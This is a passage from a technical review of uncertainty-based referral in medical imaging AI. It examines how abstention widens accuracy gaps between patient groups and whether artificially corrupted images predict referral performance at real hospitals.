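| CheXpert-device, 156,848 chest X-rays | Is there fluid around the lungs? | Support device | Rises a little, then falls |
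| CivilComments, 448,000 online comments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI, 412,349 sentence pairs | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose in all five datasets. In MultiNLI, where abstention helped every group, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

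In the chest X-rays, the misleading feature is often a chest drain, which doctors insert to remove fluid around the lungs. The model did worst on patients who had fluid but no device, whose X-rays made up only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images. These patients matter most clinically because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary data, because Jones and colleagues selected the training images so that device and diagnosis matched in 90% of them. They also tested on images from the same hospital, and the gaps could be larger or smaller at another one.

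Using Monte Carlo dropout instead of the ordinary probability did not solve the problem. The trends were similar, and on the chest X-rays the worst group gained even less from abstention.

### Why the smaller group's errors are confident

A shortcut moves the smaller group's images away from the decision boundary and onto the wrong side. Suppose half of the training images show a device, and the presence of a device matches the presence of fluid in 90% of images. Without a device, the odds are then 9 to 1 against fluid. If a patient has faint signs of fluid that double the odds, the model gives a probability of 18%, so it predicts no fluid with 82% confidence and does not refer the image. If the signs are obvious and multiply the odds by nine, the probability is 50% and the model refers the image. Clinicians therefore review the obvious cases but not the faint ones, which the model gets wrong.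 In a patient with a device, the same faint signs give a probability of 95%, so the model correctly predicts fluid.

Confident errors can also arise because the uncertainty score mostly reflects the larger group. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) describes a model that predicted patients' annual medical expenses. As the model abstained more, its error fell for women, who were the majority in the data, and rose for men. The model's estimate of how much expenses vary came mainly from the women, so it gave some men uncertainty scores that were too low.

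### When abstention widens the gap

Whether abstention helps a group depends on its margins (the model's confidence, counted as negative for wrong answers). Jones and colleagues proved that, for certain symmetric distributions of margins, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it was above 50% before abstention and lowers it if it was below. The distribution must also be "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave below the mean, as it is for a bell curve.

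Suppose the margins in two patient groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. The model is wrong on 16% of the first group and 60% of the second. If it refers every case with a margin between −1 and 1, the error rate on the remaining cases falls to 4% in the first group and rises to 68% in the second.

The theorem does not cover the chest X-rays. The model classified more than half of the worst group's images correctly, but its margins had a long tail of confident errors, and accuracy eventually fell as it referred more images.

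Referral can leave a group further behind even when the model is right on most of that group's cases. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that retains the same total number of right and wrong answers, but refers the same share of errors in every group and the same share of correct answers in every group. In the example with groups A and B, the hypothetical model would catch 34% of the errors in each group. The error rates among retained cases would be 6.5% and 16.6%, a gap of 10 points instead of 17. On all five datasets, the real models did worse on the worst-performing group than the hypothetical ones.

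If the model is right more than half the time in both groups, matching the even split at every threshold requires

f_A(0) / f_B(0) ≤ e_A / e_B

where f(0) is the density of a group's margins at zero, which indicates how common borderline cases are. With error rates of 8% and 20%, borderline cases would have to be at least 2.5 times as common in group B as in group A. The larger the initial gap in accuracy, the harder this condition is to meet. If the two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and one is simply shifted, the worse group can never do better than the even split. The chest X-ray margins came close to this case.

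### Training for equal accuracy

This analysis suggests closing the accuracy gap before adding referral. Jones and colleagues did so with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the network to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. This made accuracy without abstention much more similar across groups. The worst group's accuracy rose steadily with abstention, at about the rate expected if abstentions were split evenly across groups, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the chest X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training images but not for new patients.

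Medical results have been less consistent. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, tested group DRO and the simpler remedy of training on equal numbers of images from each group. They removed the most uncertain predictions and compared groups on the rest, which for skin lesions amounts to testing referral. The uncertainty scores came from three networks, each run 20 times with dropout.

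The skin test set contained 1,985 images of patients aged 60 or over and 1,985 of younger patients. Ordinary training gave an accuracy gap of 1.9 points between the age groups, which shrank as the researchers removed more of the uncertain predictions. Balanced training cut the initial gap to 0.6 points, but the gap grew as they removed more predictions. With group DRO, the initial gap was 1.2 points and also grew slightly. Equal accuracy on all images doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on the retained ones. Balancing also cut the training set from 18,850 images to 8,332, so some of the damage may come from having less data.

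The overall gap also hid a larger one. The ordinary model recognised 75% of melanomas in older patients and 65% in younger ones.

Mehta and colleagues ran two other tests, neither of which measured the referral of diagnoses:

- In brain tumour segmentation, they removed uncertain voxels instead of whole scans. For the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, the Dice score was 0.82 for large tumours and 0.56 for small ones. Balanced training, which left only 60 scans, reduced performance in both groups. They found no meaningful gap between groups of imaging centres, but both groups had supplied training scans.
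- In predicting Alzheimer's test scores from MRI, removing uncertain predictions widened the gap between patients under and over 70 after balanced training, and narrowed it after group DRO.

### Race, skin tone and scanner

In mammography, the choice of uncertainty score affected the gap between racial groups in how well a model agreed with radiologists. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) used Monte Carlo dropout to rate breast density on images from 33 sites. It measured agreement on the retained cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This measures the effect of referral directly, but the test patients came from the same sites as the training patients.

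| Cases excluded | Overall agreement | Race gap, entropy | Race gap, variance | Scanner gap, entropy | Scanner gap, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.646 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| 10% | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 25% | 0.682 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.040 |

With both scores, overall agreement improved but the race gap grew. The gaps varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so small differences between the scores mean little. The variance of the dropout predictions was clearly the better score for scanners.

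Before any exclusions, agreement was 0.573 for Hispanic patients and 0.647 for white patients. The two groups had almost the same average entropy, but variance was about a fifth higher for Hispanic patients, so referral by variance would probably send more of their images to a clinician. A smaller gap in agreement on the retained images may come with more frequent referral of Hispanic patients.

In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared racial groups and sexes on images from their home collection and from outside centres. Their system, TRUECAM, distinguishes two types of lung cancer, using conformal prediction to output a set of possible diagnoses. A set containing both types counts as an abstention, so a difference in average set size between groups is in effect a difference in referral rate. TRUECAM combines an SNGP network,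 designed to recognise unfamiliar images, with a step that discards tiles typical of neither cancer. With a 90% coverage target, it reduced the set-size gap between racial groups by 42% on the home images and 27% on the outside images, compared with a plain network. The gap between the sexes fell by 52% and 73% respectively. These are relative reductions, so the absolute differences may be small, and a smaller gap in referral rates does not show that errors among retained cases are equally common in each group.

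Test sets may include too few cancers on darker skin to measure how well referral works for these patients. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, tested referral on 5,920 images of skin lesions. Referring the 20% of images on which a deep ensemble was most uncertain caught about 73% of the errors and lowered the error rate from 7.4% on all images to 2.5% on the rest. The test set had at least 100 images of each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from very light (I) to deeply pigmented (VI). But it had only three to six cancers each for types IV and V, and almost none for type VI. If a model found all three cancers in a group, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%.

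Entropy was lower for images of darker skin. Koole and colleagues attribute this to the lack of cancers among these images, because benign lesions usually have low entropy. A threshold chosen on the whole test set would refer fewer images of darker skin, and these data are not enough to tell whether it would refer the right ones.

### Gaps at a shared diagnostic threshold

Studies that measure errors but not uncertainty or referral can still help predict where referral is likely to fail. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two American hospitals. Within each hospital, AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups for any model. But false alarm rates at a shared threshold differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 images without the finding,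 and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of white patients. It detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients.

If one group's scores are lower overall, then, as with the new camera, the model may miss some of that group's findings with low uncertainty and so not refer them. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this.

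Differences between hospitals can also look like differences between races. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, the AUC differed significantly by race in 40 models. The racial groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions, and the AUC differences disappeared within each hospital. A study that compares groups should therefore report results for each hospital separately.

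Moving a model to another country can also expose gaps in performance between sexes and age groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports such gaps on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. The miss rate differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of them. Some findings appeared in just over 100 images, so the largest gaps are unreliable.

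### Separate thresholds for each group

A hospital could set a referral threshold for each group, but this works only if the uncertainty score ranks the group's errors well. In the example, the score for group B was no better than chance, so the retained error would stay at 20% whether the hospital referred half of the group's images or 80% of them. If the hospital referred half of group B's images, that half would have to contain 92.5% of the group's errors to bring the retained error down to group A's 3%.

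Separate diagnostic thresholds may do more, because they move the boundary from which entropy measures uncertainty. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, though they did not test adjusting the thresholds. Adjusting them would not be enough for age, since AUC also differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. Lotfinia and colleagues also cite Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed findings by using a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which doesn't require knowing a patient's race.

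Conformal prediction can also give each group its own threshold. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) did this for Fitzpatrick skin types, using 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. With a 90% target, the gap between skin types in how often the predicted set of diagnoses contained the right one fell only from 0.026 to 0.024, while the gap in set size grew from 3.5 to 9.7. The sets were largest for the lightest and darkest skin, where they give a clinician little help. The study did not test a referral rule.

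Using a separate threshold for each group also requires more local data, because each group then needs at least about 300 retained cases with no errors. If a group makes up 3.7% of patients, as Hispanic patients did in the mammography data, reaching that minimum takes about 8,100 retained cases in total.

### Missing and disputed group labels

Many image collections do not record the patient characteristics needed to compare groups, such as race or skin type. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections used by Lotfinia and colleagues include race, and both are American. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* compared performance by age, sex and country, but not by race or ethnicity, because none of its source datasets recorded them. About 15% of Koole and colleagues' skin images had a recorded skin type.

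Patients whose group is not recorded may differ from the rest. In the skin photographs used for the conformal thresholds, 18.1% of the images with no recorded skin type showed a cancer, a higher share than for any of the six skin types. A hospital that sets a separate threshold for each group would also need one for these patients.

A patient's recorded race can change between hospital visits, so Lotfinia and colleagues used the most frequent entry. The measured gap between groups also depends on how many groups there are. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), which measured accuracy and not referral, dividing patients into six skin tones instead of three raised one network's largest accuracy gap from 8.1 to 11.2 points and another's from 5.1 to 11.5. Finer groups can reveal differences that broad ones hide, but they contain fewer patients, and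 with several small groups, chance usually produces some gap between the best and worst even if the model works equally well for all of them.

Software can also search for groups in which a model does badly without being given a list of groups to check. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports one such group, patients with support devices who needed an interpreter. The model was right on 89% of their images but detected only 37% of the positive cases. A hospital could run the same search on its retained cases if it had confirmed diagnoses for them.

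## Whether artificially corrupted images predict referral at real sites

Testing a referral system at a new site requires labelled images from that site, and many developers have none. Instead, they often use software to blur, darken or add noise to images from their own hospital, and test the model on the altered copies.

### Why developers use corrupted images

Corrupted images are easy to produce, and the developer can choose how strong the corruption is. Blurring a photograph in software does not change whether the eye has retinopathy, so the original diagnosis still applies. *MNIST-C*, a 2019 collection of corrupted handwritten digits, similarly uses corruptions meant to be strong enough to cause errors but weak enough to leave the digits recognisable.

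Corrupted copies of images show the same patients as the originals, with the same disease rate and labels from the same graders. Corruption can therefore imitate, at best, a change of scanner or camera, but not changes in population, disease frequency or labelling practice.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) made corrupted images the standard test of uncertainty. It used corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed to test accuracy. The main experiments used everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Sixteen kinds of distortion at five strengths gave 80 altered versions of each test set. Other experiments used rotated digits, messages from online discussion groups, online advertisements and genetic sequences.

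Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whatever the method, although the researchers had hoped that entropy would rise as accuracy fell. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Monte Carlo dropout usually came next, ahead of temperature scaling and of methods that put uncertainty only in the last layer. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered and slightly altered images but fell behind as the distortion increased. Variational inference was the best method on digits but was hard to train on larger problems.

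*Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) reused the same 80 corrupted versions. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) recalibrated networks on pixelated images, which improved their calibration on other kinds of corruption. The RETINA benchmark used a real change of country instead of corruption, and there mean-field variational inference ranked errors better than the deep ensemble.

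### The same scores under corruption and at a new hospital

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) introduced the FD-Shifts benchmark, which tests confidence scores on both corruptions and real shifts. It compared twelve scores using the average retained error over all referral rates. The corrupted images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. One real shift was a new hospital in the Camelyon17 lymph-node slides. The table gives the ranks of eight of the scores for ordinary convolutional networks, where 1 is best and ties share a rank.

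| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Predictive entropy | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, softmax | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| ConfidNet | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Deep Gamblers with dropout | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 12 | 12 | 12 |

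The published ranks of the twelve scores correlate at 0.88 between the two corruption tests, but at about −0.1 between either test and the new hospital. A developer who chose a score by its CIFAR-100 results would have picked Deep Gamblers with dropout, which ranked second to last at the hospital.

Much of this disagreement comes from the networks' accuracy, not from how they rank their errors. Deep Gamblers with dropout was right on only 65% of the new hospital's tiles, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. Jaeger and colleagues also report the AUC for detecting errors, which does not depend on the overall error rate. When the scores are ranked by this AUC, their rankings on corrupted images correlate with their rankings at the new hospital at about 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and 0.8 for CIFAR-10.

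Results on corrupted photographs and at the new hospital also agree better for vision transformers, with a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 even when measured by average retained error. Most of that agreement arises because the transformers chosen for Monte Carlo dropout were less accurate than the others on corrupted photographs and much less accurate at the new hospital.

Neither result settles whether artificially corrupted images predict referral at real sites, because the corruptions and the hospital change involved different images, tasks and networks. The study also includes only one new hospital, where results varied so much between training runs that the researchers ran ten instead of the usual five.

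Still, a new hospital seems to worsen the ranking more than corruption does at similar accuracy. The ordinary network was right on 72.8% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 73.9% of the new hospital's tiles. Its AUC for detecting errors with the softmax score fell from 93.7 on unshifted images to 86.5 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and from 89.2 to 71.2 at the new hospital. With the bell-curve estimate used earlier for pathology, referring 20% of cases would catch about 54% of the errors on the corrupted images and 38% at the new hospital. The number of classes also differs, so the gap is only a rough guide.

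### How the two kinds of change affect the referral curve

Blur and noise remove information from an image. If they make the signs of disease fainter, the score should move towards the decision boundary and entropy should rise. A new camera can instead move scores across the boundary, as in the example of the healthy eyes, and leave the model just as confident.

Suppose a model's margins at its home site (the sizes of its scores, counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones) are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so that 7% of its diagnoses are wrong. Blur lowers the mean to 1. A new camera leaves the scores of 72% of images unchanged but reverses the sign of the other 28%, so that a healthy eye that scored −3 now scores +3. In both cases the model is wrong on 31% of images, but referral has very different effects.

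| Images | Retained error, no referral | 20% referred | 50% referred | 80% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 7% | 2% | 0.3% | below 0.1% |
| Blurred | 31% | 27% | 21% | 13% |
| New camera | 31% | 29% | 28% | 28% |

The curve for blurred images keeps improving, while the curve for the new camera is almost flat. A fixed threshold makes the difference larger. The threshold that refers 20% of images at the home site would refer 47% of the blurred ones, so staff would notice that something was wrong. It would still refer 20% of the images from the new camera.

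Real scanners probably do some of both, and the camera in this example is an extreme case. Referral can still work fairly well if a camera adds the same amount to every score, as the earlier examples showed. But a developer who tests only with blur will tend to see the curve that improves.

### When corruption also produces confident errors

Corruption does not always raise uncertainty. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial photographs. They kept each network fixed, trained a simple classifier on its features, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

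On clean images, leaving out the 10% that the networks were least confident about raised their accuracy. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption became more severe, and turned slightly negative for a few networks. Nearly all the networks became overconfident.

Part of the fall was unavoidable, because the largest possible gain shrinks as accuracy drops. If a network classifies a fraction *a* of the images correctly and at least 10% are wrong, removing 10% of the images with a perfect ranking would raise accuracy to *a* / 0.9. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, so the largest possible gain was about 9 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15% and the largest possible gain was less than 2 points.

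A fairer measure is how far the average retained error exceeds that of a perfect ranking. Under motion blur, the mildest of the three corruptions, accuracy was still 47% at the highest level, but this excess error rose from 0.045 to 0.148, so the ranking itself had become worse. Under sensor noise, the excess error first rose and then fell, which Lehmann and colleagues attribute to accuracy being close to chance.

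One proposed explanation for overconfidence on corrupted images is that some networks' features hardly change when an image is corrupted, so the classifier's confidence does not fall. The features of networks pretrained on satellite images changed least, and these networks made more confident errors than those pretrained on everyday photographs. This evidence is correlational, and one network whose features also changed little was the least overconfident of all.

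Severe corruption can therefore also flatten the referral curve, so a flat curve alone does not show which kind of change caused it. Lehmann and colleagues say that their corruptions approximate real shift but do not replace it.

### Tests on medical images

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built the largest medical collection of corrupted images, *MedMNIST-C*, but they measured no uncertainty and included no outside hospitals, so their results don't show whether corrupted images predict referral at real sites. They corrupted 12 medical datasets covering nine kinds of imaging and matched the corruptions to each kind, such as air bubbles and stain deposits on tissue slides, speckle noise on ultrasound and dark corners on skin photographs. Averaged over the datasets, the balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% to 56.2%, while that of a vision transformer fell only from 78.9% to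 72.0%. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) describes a similar collection, MediMeta-C, with seven corruptions at five levels.

Some recent studies measure uncertainty, but only on artificially corrupted images. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) added noise to computer-generated brain tumour scans and found that the average entropy of a slice rose with its segmentation error, with a correlation of 0.88 for one network and 0.53 for another. These results may not carry over to real sites. Mardhani found on real retinal images that a ranking which worked well on the original collection worked poorly on another.

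Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues (2024) produced both kinds of change in one artificial dataset, *Arctique*. They used 3D graphics software to build, slice, stain and photograph virtual colon tissue, so they could change one feature at a time and knew the correct label of every pixel. They measured uncertainty with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and a deep ensemble.

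In the first test, gradually removing the stain from the cell nuclei lowered accuracy and raised uncertainty with all four methods. In the second, the networks mistook added red blood cells for eosinophils, a type of immune cell that also looks red. Accuracy fell again, but uncertainty hardly changed, and with the ensemble it fell slightly.

Fading the stain removes information, as blur does, while the blood cells add misleading information, as a new camera does. The first test was finding nuclei and the second was naming cell types, so the task could explain some of the difference in results. Both changes are also simulated. The experiment shows that a simulated change can cause confident errors if a developer thinks of the right one, but a real hospital may introduce a change that nobody thought to simulate.

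*Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts* (Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert, 2024) compared artificial changes with a real one. It used a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 20 networks, and cSGHMC, a Bayesian sampling method that restarts repeatedly to find different settings of the weights.

| Change | Methods with the highest entropy | Methods with the lowest entropy |
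|---|---|---|
| Noise added to brain MRI | cSGHMC, Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble, single network |
| Blank rectangles in kidney CT | cSGHMC | Monte Carlo dropout |
| Abdominal CT replaced by MRI | Ensemble, cSGHMC (slightly) | Monte Carlo dropout, single network |

All the methods segmented the organs much less accurately when the images changed from CT to MRI, the one real change, but none had high entropy. Monte Carlo dropout responded strongly to noise but not to the other two changes, so a noise test alone would have made it look safer than it was. However, each change was tested on a different dataset, and going from CT to MRI is a much larger change than switching hospitals.

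Bungert and colleagues came closest to a direct test by running the same networks on corrupted images and on real shifts. Of the four scores compared earlier, the same one was best in both tests on chest X-rays, but not on cell images. None of these studies correlates the quality of the uncertainty ranking under corruption with its quality at several outside hospitals, so whether one predicts the other in medical imaging is still an open question.

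### An experiment that would answer the question

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) ran a similar experiment for accuracy, correlating how well each model resisted each artificial change with how well it resisted each natural one. According to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), resistance to artificial blur predicts resistance to real blur, but other experiments found no correlation between the usual artificial corruptions and natural ones.

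The answer can also depend on the task. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) tested models that answer questions about lung scans, using artificial nodules instead of corruptions. The model that was best on artificial scans was also best on real ones at detecting nodules and judging their size, but never at naming the part of the lung that contained the nodule.

For referral, a study could train about a dozen methods on images from one hospital and apply them unchanged to corrupted copies of its test images and to labelled images from many other hospitals. For each corruption and each site, the researchers would refer the 20% of cases each method is most uncertain about and rank the methods by the share of errors caught. They would then calculate the rank correlation between each corruption's ranking and each site's. With twelve methods, chance gives a correlation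 above 0.59 or below −0.59 about one time in twenty, so the researchers could detect only a strong relationship from a single site.

Each site also needs enough model errors to tell the methods apart. If a model makes 100 errors at a site and referral catches half of them, the estimated share caught has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 400 errors, the standard error is 2.5 points. Getting 400 errors takes about 4,000 labelled images if the model is wrong on a tenth of them.

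Corrupted images are useful for choosing a referral method only if they predict how methods rank at new sites better than uncorrupted images from the original site do, so the study would need to compare the two. The researchers would also have to correlate the rankings at the real sites with one another, because no corruption can predict a ranking that changes from one hospital to the next.

The ranking of uncertainty scores can change sharply between outside sites. *SpatialUQ* (2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout with a new score that measures how inconsistent a model's predictions are across an image, using a network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. On CheXpert, the new score was better at detecting errors, with an AUC of 0.708 compared with 0.599 for Monte Carlo dropout. On VinBigData, a Vietnamese collection, Monte Carlo dropout was better, with an AUC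 of 0.764 compared with 0.614. A study that tested on only one of these collections would have chosen the worse score for the other.

### Uses for corrupted images

Artificially corrupted images directly test referral on faults that occur in every hospital, such as blur from patient movement or poor lighting. A developer can measure how the referral rate and the share of errors caught change as a fault gets worse, and find the point at which referral stops helping. A clinic could then decide when staff should retake the image.

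Artificially corrupted images may also help rule out bad methods. DeVries and Taylor's score came last both under CIFAR corruptions and at the new hospital in FD-Shifts. That is only one example, and a good result under corruption is less informative, as the results for Deep Gamblers with dropout showed.

A third use is to predict how much accuracy a model will lose. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) used artificial changes to learn how a change in average confidence relates to a change in accuracy, then predicted accuracy under natural changes better than the other methods it tested. Hospitals should be careful with this method, because in Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' pathology study the change in a single model's average confidence was useless as a warning.

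Adding corrupted images to the training data can also improve the model itself. Di Salvo and colleagues did this with a small network and raised its average AUC on corrupted test images by 9.2 points, from 84.1. On categories of corruption left out of training, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from a general-purpose method. Developers who train with corrupted images therefore need to reserve some kinds of corruption for testing.
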